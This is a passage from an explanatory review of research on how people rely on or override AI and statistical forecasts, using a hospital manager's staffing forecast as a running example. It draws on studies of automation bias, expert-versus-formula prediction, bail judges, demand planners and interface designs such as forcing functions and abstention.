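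People's average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and it didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. The incentives and feedback also improved their performance without the chatbot. They still did worse when the chatbot was set to be wrong than when they had no chatbot, with 46% accuracy compared with 64%.

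The word "surrender" suggests that people stopped thinking, which the experiments could not show because they recorded only people's answers. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A forecaster can also decline to answer, but AI advice seems to make people much less willing to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

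The researchers chose questions that the AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used saved wrong answers. People without AI then declined 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people with access to the saved answers. In the last experiment, the researchers displayed the advice automatically, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

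People with AI also gave fewer correct answers. In the experiments that didn't pay for accuracy, they answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Since they attempted more questions but got fewer right, the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. One experiment asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When they weren't paid for accuracy, the average rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

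Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. Under that rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the first of these experiments, paid participants answered too often both with and without AI, but AI made their losses much larger. Those with AI answered 17% of the questions correctly and declined 2%, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average. Those without AI answered 33% correctly, declined 21% and lost about 1 cent.

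Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, the participants can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and they often had only their own memory of a film to check the advice against. Some leading models got most of the questions right when the researchers tried them. Someone who trusts an AI because it has usually been right may be acting reasonably and still get all six questions wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much. With such advice, answering more often could be an improvement.

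In an interview with IBM Think, Capraro said people normally combine a human adviser's opinion with their own, whereas these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". That may be true, but the experiments didn't test this difference, because no group got the same wrong answers from a person. Participants might also have stopped saying "I don't know" if a confident film critic had given them an answer.

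### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared human and automated advisers. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 people of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Each person had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

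On the easier images, where people could check the shapes against a guide, members of the public switched to the AI's recommendation in 18.2% of trials where it was wrong, and cadets in 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Across all trials with AI advice, only about half of which had wrong advice, the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% and cadets in 3.9%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference in either group. Cadets switched nearly twice as often if they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the public hardly responded to this information.

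Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets better calibrated. That's plausible, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is almost guessing has little to lose by switching to another opinion, even if it turns out to be wrong. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

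The same paper reports "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials for both groups. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so if this were the rate of rejecting good advice, people would have rejected nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The figure seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already agreed with the AI and so did not need to change.

Kahn and colleagues give a serious example of people rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

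### Why the findings differ

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose people get advice in 1,000 cases, and the advice is wrong in 100. In 80 of those 100, the person's own answer is right, but the person abandons it in 24. In the other 20, the person has already made the same mistake as the adviser and sticks to it. A study could count all 44 wrong final answers, or only the 24 cases in which someone gave up a right answer.

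| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, out of all cases | 2.4% |
| Right answers abandoned, out of cases with wrong advice | 24% |
| Right answers abandoned, out of right answers that met wrong advice | 30% |
| Final answers that match wrong advice, out of cases with wrong advice | 44% |

The 7% in the pathology study is the first kind of figure, and the 80% in Shaw and Nave's study is close to the last kind. Part of the apparent difference between cautious specialists and gullible puzzle-solvers therefore comes from how the two figures were calculated.

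People's trust in algorithms also depends on the kind of task. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. How subjective a task seems can't fully explain people's trust, since Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms even when judging attraction.

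Expertise reduced the radiologists' and pathologists' reliance on AI, which may be appropriate. If a specialist's errors are as small as the model's, she should give the model's forecast a weight of 0.5, while a novice whose errors are twice as large should give it 0.8. But experts can also overestimate themselves. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals gave advice less weight than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced specialists may underuse accurate advice.

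Visible errors had different effects in different experiments. In Dietvorst's study, seeing outcomes made people less likely to choose the better forecaster. In Shaw and Nave's study, which used puzzles, feedback and payments together helped people reject wrong advice and accept right advice. A likely reason for the difference is that people can rework a puzzle and see why an answer is wrong, whereas one wrong forecast is weak evidence about a forecasting model and people tend to read too much into it.

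People also differ in how well they judge their advisers. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milan-Bicocca, reports research in which advice improved people's performance less than it could have because they took too little account of the advisers' characteristics. Joshua Zonca, a researcher it quotes, compares this to following an investment tip from a boastful friend over one from a cautious friend who is often right. This mistake is easy to make with a language model that writes equally fluently about everything.

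The difficulty of checking advice probably matters most for forecasts. A pilot can glance at another gauge, and a cadet can compare a wing with a picture. A film detail is harder to check without the film. On Friday, the manager cannot check how many patients will arrive on Monday. She can only examine the assumptions behind the forecast, which takes longer than looking at a gauge, and nothing on the screen prompts her to do it.

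### Present judgements and future events

Most of these experiments didn't involve forecasts. In the cockpit, mammogram, tumour, puzzle, film and aircraft studies, each task already had a correct answer, which participants could often have worked out from the information they were given. Dietvorst's participants did make forecasts, but of results the researchers already had. Among the tasks used by Logg and colleagues, the song charts and some questions about business and world events come closest to real forecasting.

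What counts as an error depends on whether people have a reliable way to check the aid when they decide. A student who follows an aid when it contradicts a gauge that is always right has made a mistake, whatever happens next. A manager who follows a forecast of 140 patients and gets 170 hasn't necessarily relied on it too much, since good forecasts are sometimes wrong.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested AI advice on events that hadn't happened yet. Some of their 991 participants used a language model instructed to forecast well, others used one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group used an older model that gave no forecasts. Both groups with forecasting assistants were about 23% more accurate than the control group. One unusual question strongly affected the results, and without it, the improvement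 was 43% with the good assistant and 28% with the biased one. Flawed advice can therefore still help, perhaps because discussing a question with an assistant makes people think about it for longer.

The other studies weren't about the future, but several resemble forecasting after a distribution shift. Participants brought trust formed elsewhere, usually with systems that worked fairly well, and the researchers then gave them advice that was wrong half the time or nearly always. Most people kept giving the advice more weight than its accuracy justified. But nobody had told them that anything was different, whereas the hospital manager knows about the closure. The experiments are better evidence about a manager who hasn't heard about the closure, or who has heard but hasn't connected it with the forecast.

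The same manager could make both errors within a few months. On ordinary Tuesdays she compares the forecast with the number of patients who came, and after several visible misses she may reject a model that still forecasts better than she does. If the misses are small and she is busy on Fridays, she may stop checking, and then she won't notice that the week of the closure is different.

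## When to overrule the forecast

A manager who connects the closure with the forecast can replace the model's 140 with her own number. People who override forecasts usually believe they have a good reason, and researchers have been checking since the 1920s how often they are right.

### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. An expert can think the facts over (the clinical method), or a formula or table can combine them the same way every time (the statistical method). Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which students would get good grades. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well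 as the experts in every one of those studies.

Perhaps the earliest comparison of expert judgment with a statistical forecast dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting favourable and unfavourable factors from a list of 21, and three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they gave no forecast for many of the cases.

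Grove later collected 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. A study counted as a clear win only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that experts did relatively worse when they had interview data.

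A formula can forecast better than human judges even without well-chosen weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described forecasts of graduate students' grades based on ten facts about each student. The judges' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.60 for a formula that weighted all ten facts equally and 0.50 for a formula fitted to the judges' own forecasts. The fitted formula beat the judges because it applied their weights more consistently than they did.

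If a formula has been much more accurate than experts in several clinics, it will probably keep part of its lead in the next one, unless there is a positive reason to think the patients there are very different, as there may be when a hospital across town has closed. An expert may object that a formula from elsewhere won't suit her own patients, but Grove and Meehl reply that she also learned her judgement elsewhere, with other patients.

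### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case for overruling a formula. Suppose a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep the 0.84. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but this one means the professor won't go.

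Grove and Meehl accept the exception but doubt that experts can apply it widely. When experts and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, but the studies show that they don't.

But in many disagreements, the expert has no special fact that the formula leaves out, and may have weighed the usual facts badly. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 200 yes-or-no cases. In 160 of them, the expert has no special fact and is right 35% of the time. In the other 40, she has found a real one and is right 80% of the time.

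| Policy for the 200 disagreements | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Always follow the expert | 88 |
| Always follow the formula | 112 |
| Follow the formula except for real broken legs | 136 |

Here the expert does worse than the formula overall, but forbidding all overrides would lose 24 correct forecasts. Grove and Meehl raise this possibility and write that, if research confirmed it, experts should learn to follow the formula in general and set a high threshold for overruling it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had addressed the question.

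A high threshold for overriding the forecast makes sense because exceptions are easy to imagine. If 30 kinds of unusual event could affect the emergency department, and each has an independent 3% chance of happening in a given week, at least one will happen in about 60% of weeks. A manager who overrides the forecast whenever something unusual is going on will override it in most weeks. People also remember the times they corrected a forecast better than the times they made one worse.

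The hip cast is also a much better reason to overrule the forecast than most, because anyone can see that the professor is wearing it and everyone knows that it limits a person's movement. A rumour about a flu outbreak is a weaker reason, since both the outbreak and its effect are in doubt. The closure is in between. Nobody disputes that it happened or that it will bring more patients, but how many is uncertain.

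### How likely the cue has to be

The manager doesn't have to be certain to overrule the forecast. Suppose she counts a forecast as right if it comes within 15 patients of the actual number. Her reason for overruling it is the "cue", and the cue is "real" if it has a large effect that the model has missed.

| | Model right | Manager right |
|---|---|---|
| Cue is real | 20% | 80% |
| Cue is not real | 80% | 60% |

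Overruling gains 60 percentage points of accuracy if the cue is real and loses 20 if it isn't. If p is the share of such cases in which the cue is real, overruling pays when

60 · p > 20 · (1 − p)

or p > 25%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. It is fairly low here because the gain is three times the loss.

The threshold rises quickly for weaker cues. If the model would be right 60% of the time and the manager 70% when the cue is real, overruling gains only 10 points, and she should do it only if the cue is real in more than 67% of such cases. The threshold also rises if her own forecasts are poor. If she is right only 40% of the time when the cue isn't real, and the other figures in the table stay the same, the threshold is 40%.

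A cue is useful only if several things are true at once, so their probabilities have to be multiplied. Suppose she is 80% sure that a report of a flu outbreak is true, 60% sure that an outbreak would bring many extra patients, and 50% sure that the model hasn't already taken it into account through last week's arrivals. If each figure assumes that the ones before it hold, there is a 24% chance that all three are true, which is just below the first threshold. People often forget to ask whether the model has already taken the cue into account, although a phone call to the analyst might settle it.

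### Estimating the share from past overrides

She can estimate p from a log of her overrides that includes the model's original forecast, her replacement, her reason and the outcome. With the figures in the table, the share of overrides in which the model would have been right is

m = 0.2 · p + 0.8 · (1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6 · p

so p = (0.8 − m)/0.6. If the model would have been right in 20 of 40 logged overrides, m is 0.5 and p is also 0.5, well above the threshold.

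The formula depends on the 20% and 80% in the table, which are guesses. A simpler check is to compare how often she and the model were each right. If she was right in 28 of the 40 cases and the model in 20, her overrides have helped so far, but with only 40 cases this could be luck. Suppose she alone was right in 14 cases, the model alone was right in 6, and in the rest both were right or both were wrong. If her overrides made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would still happen about 12% of the time.

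The log should also include the weeks in which she disagreed with the model but let its forecast stand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* sorts disagreements into four groups, according to whether the person or the AI was right at first and whether the person then switched. If she logs only her overrides, she records only the cases in which she kept her own answer, and she can't tell how often she gave up a correct one. She also needs to write down her estimate before she looks at the forecast, because she can't tell whether she relies on the model from weeks in which the two match.

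Grove and Meehl note that tracking how often forecasts are right takes little expertise. The staff are making the forecasts anyway, so a supervised clerk can tally the hits and misses.

### Adjustments to demand forecasts

At companies that make or sell goods, software forecasts the demand for each product from past sales, and planners then override many of the forecasts. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 such forecasts and their outcomes at four companies. At three of the four, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average.

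The evidence from planners looks better for human judgement than Grove's 136 studies do, probably because the planners had important facts that the software lacked. The software worked from sales histories, while a planner might know about next month's promotion or a customer who was about to leave. In most of Grove's studies the experts had extra information too, but they were judging people, and it is much harder to tell what an interview answer means for a patient's future than what a promotion means for sales.

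Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. A planner usually has a specific reason for changing a forecast by half, but may only be tinkering when changing it by 3%. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues read as a sign of optimism.

An adjustment in the right direction can still increase the error if it is too large. When a forecast is too low by e, raising it reduces the error only if the increase is less than 2e. If the model forecasts 140 patients and 150 come, any increase of less than 20 would have reduced the error, but raising the forecast to 170 would have doubled it.

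*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and large downward adjustments again did best. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to cues that had little bearing on demand. This weakens the favourable reading of the 2009 results, though averages across six datasets can hide planners who do have useful information.

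### Bail judges

In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a recommendation based on a risk score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied what happens when judges ignore the recommendation.

Courts never learn how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the fact that cases were assigned to judges almost at random and some judges released far more people than others. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the overrides by the judges who did worse were no better than random.

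The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less to striking events. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on AI in the courts, notes that the study covered only 62 judges. So the successful group was about six people, too few to say with much confidence what makes someone good at overriding the algorithm. A court that wanted to give its best judges more discretion would also have to choose them by their results on past cases and then check their results on new ones, since a few out of 62 will look good by luck.

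Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found less reason to trust the algorithm when they analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw its risk score in some cases and not in others. The score didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the algorithm's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who often overruled them in favour of release could be correcting a consistent error.

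A judge who departs from a recommendation may still agree with the forecast. Two people can agree that a defendant has a 15% chance of missing his court date and still disagree about whether that risk justifies jailing him. It would therefore be a mistake to count every departure as a failed forecast.

Overrides can also be unfair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations to release Black defendants more often than they did for similar white defendants. The tool was meant to reduce the use of bail, but racial disparities grew and the total number of releases didn't rise. A court that checked only the average accuracy of overrides could miss this disparity.

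### Overrides when conditions have changed

People often defend overrides by pointing to errors in the data and to unusual cases, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms? (2026)* gives both as reasons for letting a judge overrule an algorithm. Some evidence suggests that people can spot bad data. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call workers, who could compare each score with the caller's account, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them which were which.

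Saleel Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer whose staff could override an automated ordering tool. Overrides lowered profits on average but raised them for products early in their sales life. These products had little sales history for the tool to learn from, so the result fits the idea that overrides are more useful where past data are a weaker guide to the future. A new product differs from a structural break, though, because everyone can see that it is new.

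There is little evidence on whether people's overrides improved during breaks like the pandemic. The 2009 demand study predates it. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021) describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because the arrival of Covid patients had raised fears of false alarms. Overriding every forecast at once was reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the doctors' own judgement of sepsis risk was more accurate than the model that month.

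The 2025 gold correction to GDPNow halved the model's error and is a better-documented success. It closely resembled the broken-leg case, in which people know a fact that the model doesn't account for. Economists could see the gold imports in the trade figures, knew how they entered the calculation, and removed only their estimated effect. But this is a single case, and someone chose to report it after a large, public error.

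In theory a break could help or hurt the person who overrules. More of her cues will be real, but her experience comes from before the break. Suppose that when a cue is real, she is right only 30% of the time and the model 20%. The gain from overruling is then 10 points instead of 60, and with the same 20-point loss as before, the threshold rises from 25% to 67%. During a break she therefore needs to ask both whether the model has gone wrong and whether she has any information about the new conditions.

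### Combining the forecasts

The hospital can compromise by staffing for any number between the model's 140 and the manager's 170. Grove and Meehl reject the compromise of using both methods because a dental school can't both admit and reject the same applicant, but that reason doesn't apply to staffing levels. If an expert and a formula are equally accurate, as in 64 of Grove's studies, their average is usually more accurate than either, as long as they make different mistakes.

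Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) found at five companies that combining a statistical model with managers' forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. They recommended weighting the two equally. Similarly, the combined flu model was more accurate than either Google's estimates or the regression on official figures.

Letting a person see the model's forecast and then make the final decision has a poorer record. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people without AI. Both results would occur if the teams outperformed the person but not the AI.

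Teams of people and AI tended to beat either one alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is likely because people who are better than the AI are also better at telling when to ignore it. *Man and machine* describes an example of the second pattern, an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations forecast better than a control group but much worse than the algorithm.

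Schoenegger and colleagues' trial of forecasting assistants shows that the assistants helped people, but not that people improved on the assistants' own forecasts. In another paper, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), Schoenegger's group gave two language models the median human forecast on each question and asked them to update their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. The test had only 31 questions, so the exact figures could easily change. The result still suggests that language models, like people, have trouble giving another forecast the right weight.

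In ordinary weeks, the manager would probably do better to fix the model's weight in advance than to decide every Friday how much she agrees with it. But a fixed weight fails when she knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, as in the broken-leg example. If the equation gives a 0.84 probability that the professor will go to the movies, but his leg is in a cast and the real probability is near zero, averaging the two gives 0.42, which is far too high.

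### When agreement means little

How much an average helps depends on how far the two forecasts share their errors. If each has a typical error of 10, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

10 · √((1 + ρ)/2)

If two forecasts each have a typical error of 10, their average has a typical error of 7.1 when the errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 9.5, hardly better than a single forecast. If every pair of forecasts has that correlation, averaging more of them can't bring the error below 8.9.

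Agreement between forecasters can be misleading when their errors are not independent. Suppose two forecasters are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the second copies the first, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. If the second copies the first on a random half of the questions and errs independently on the rest, they are right 86% of the time when they agree.

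In the week of the closure, the manager might estimate 140 before she opens the model, then find that it forecasts 140 too. The match is no evidence that 140 still holds, because both figures come from the Mondays before the closure.

### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose the manager starts out thinking a busy Monday and a quiet one are equally likely. Flu reports make a busy day three times as likely as a quiet one, but she knows the main road will be shut, which makes a quiet day four times as likely as a busy one. Her odds of a busy day are therefore 3 to 4, so she expects a quiet one. The model uses the same flu reports but has no data on the road, and it gives odds of 3 to 1 for a busy day. If she multiplies her odds by the model's as if its forecast were new evidence, she counts the flu reports twice,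 gets 9 to 4, and switches to expecting a busy day.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who counts test results twice by adding them to an AI recommendation that already includes them. The paper defines the benefit of AI advice as the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would do better without the advice.

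The same group tested its theory on data in Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a person answers a yes-or-no question according to the sign of

w_H · ℓ_H + w_A · ℓ_A

where ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the logarithms of the odds that the person's and the AI's evidence support. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the two are equally capable, the best weight on each is 1/(1 + λ), so both weights shrink as the overlap grows. A person who completely neglects the overlap instead gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β, whatever λ is. Here β measures trust, and 1 means that she doesn't discount the AI at all.

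For such a person, weak AI advice lowers accuracy only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. With β = 1, this means she must already have more than half of the AI's evidence. If she gives the AI no extra weight, the harm is also small. By the paper's accuracy formula, even completely redundant advice lowers the accuracy of a person with β = 1 by at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. Giving the AI too much weight does more harm. If she is right 76% of the time alone and gives three times the normal weight to a redundant AI that is right 62% of the time, her accuracy falls to 71%.

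Kong and colleagues then used ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, stated their confidence, read a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, less than the 88.4% that GPT-4o got alone. Workers with Llama got 79.5% right and Llama alone got 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

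Workers clearly relied too little on the AI. They gave its evidence a weight of about 0.285, roughly a quarter of the optimal weight in the model. Despite the paper's title, the data gave little support to correlation neglect as the main problem. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The analysis rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored it completely, but the overlap was too small to show clearly how much of it they noticed. At the weight workers gave the AI, the overlap would have to exceed 0.86 before weak advice could do harm.

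MIT's news report on the study, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), opens by stating that even the most capable AI assistant won't improve a person's accuracy if the person doesn't realise it is repeating what they already know. The study's theory allows for this, but in the experiment AI help raised accuracy by 21 points.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule for choosing between the worker's answer and the AI's when the two differed. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. It followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers. But the rule relied partly on how often the AI got that particular question right over repeated attempts, which nobody could know without the answer key. A worker who always copied GPT-4o's answer would have scored 88.4%, which supports trusting it more even without the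 simulation. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

Overlap may be a bigger problem for forecasts than it was in ChatBench, where it ranged from almost nothing in moral reasoning to about 0.20 in mathematics. A manager and a model that have both learned from the same hospital's records probably overlap far more than that. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the economist Alex Moehring suggested training AI systems to concentrate on information that people aren't already using. For the hospital, that could mean a model that tracks ambulance calls across the region while the manager follows local news.

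However, the theory assumes that the person knows how accurate the AI is before deciding how far to discount it. After the closure, the manager no longer knows how accurate her model is.

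## How to organise human review of forecasts

Even when a hospital can't tell how accurate its model is, it can decide how the manager reviews the forecast each Friday, including whether she writes down her own number first, what her screen shows, how much time she has and who checks her decisions later. Researchers have tested most of these choices, and some popular ones have little effect.

### Committing to a forecast first

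A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one design, workers chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

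The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table gives the share of meals for which workers found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the forcing designs, workers followed 48% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. But their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. If forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, it improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The 5-point loss is a rough inference, but it suggests that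 forcing could lower accuracy with a model that is nearly always right.

The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that committing first works better than the other two. Workers found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can reduce performance.

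Later evidence is mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

Another reason for the manager to write down her own forecast before seeing the AI's is that a log of her overrides has to include it. This takes a minute, though she may then feel obliged to defend her forecast.

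### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In one set of experiments, groups of about 100 online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive, with advice from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89% right, better than the AI alone or people working without it. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer did not raise accuracy further, as it helped workers when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

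Fluent text can have a similar effect. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI did better than the people working alone, but adding a written rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often without improving their decisions.

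Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and an AI that named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, so they could spot where a wrong route went through a wall. Others got a list of turns, which they had to trace themselves. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the maze.

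This means the manager should be able to check the forecast's assumptions quickly. If the screen shows "average of the last eight Mondays: 136; adjustment for cold weather: +4; other hospitals: not included", she can see in seconds that the model doesn't account for the closure. A paragraph about typical winter demand would take longer to read, and she might miss the omission.

In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed displays changed how often participants followed the AI's advice but did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. A hospital that tests a new display therefore has to measure how often staff follow the AI separately for right and wrong forecasts.

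### Confidence and warnings

Stated confidence can help in some tasks, as it may have with the beer reviews, but it hasn't reliably improved joint decisions. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* reports that Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments found no significant effect from either explanations or confidence scores.

Stated confidence can also go out of date, as the manager's 90% range did after the closure. The hospital could show her how often the last 20 ranges contained the outcome. This would reveal a large problem within a few months, though not in the first week.

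The wording of a warning may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that warning people about the AI's errors in medical tasks made them less likely to adopt its bias. "Wrong in one case out of five" and "80% accurate" give the same information, but the first draws attention to the errors.

Software can also flag unfamiliar inputs, such as a temperature above any in the training data, but not changes in things it doesn't measure. If the model has no input for neighbouring hospitals, the software will give no warning of the closure, and the manager may take that to mean the week is ordinary. The screen could instead prompt her every Friday to record whether any nearby hospital, clinic or main road has opened or closed since the model's last update. She would need time to find out, or she would soon enter "no" out of habit.

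### Models that abstain

A model abstains when it gives no forecast for a case, usually because it is likely to be wrong. This improves accuracy only if whoever makes the forecast instead is right more often on those cases. Suppose a model is right in 90% of 80 ordinary cases and 50% of 20 unusual ones, so it gets 82 of the 100 right. If it abstains on the unusual cases and a manager forecasts them instead, the total rises to 84 if she gets 60% of them right but falls to 80 if she gets only 40% right.

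People may also treat the remaining advice differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. One group got AI advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when it judged its input useful, and it gave them none on two of the first six decisions.

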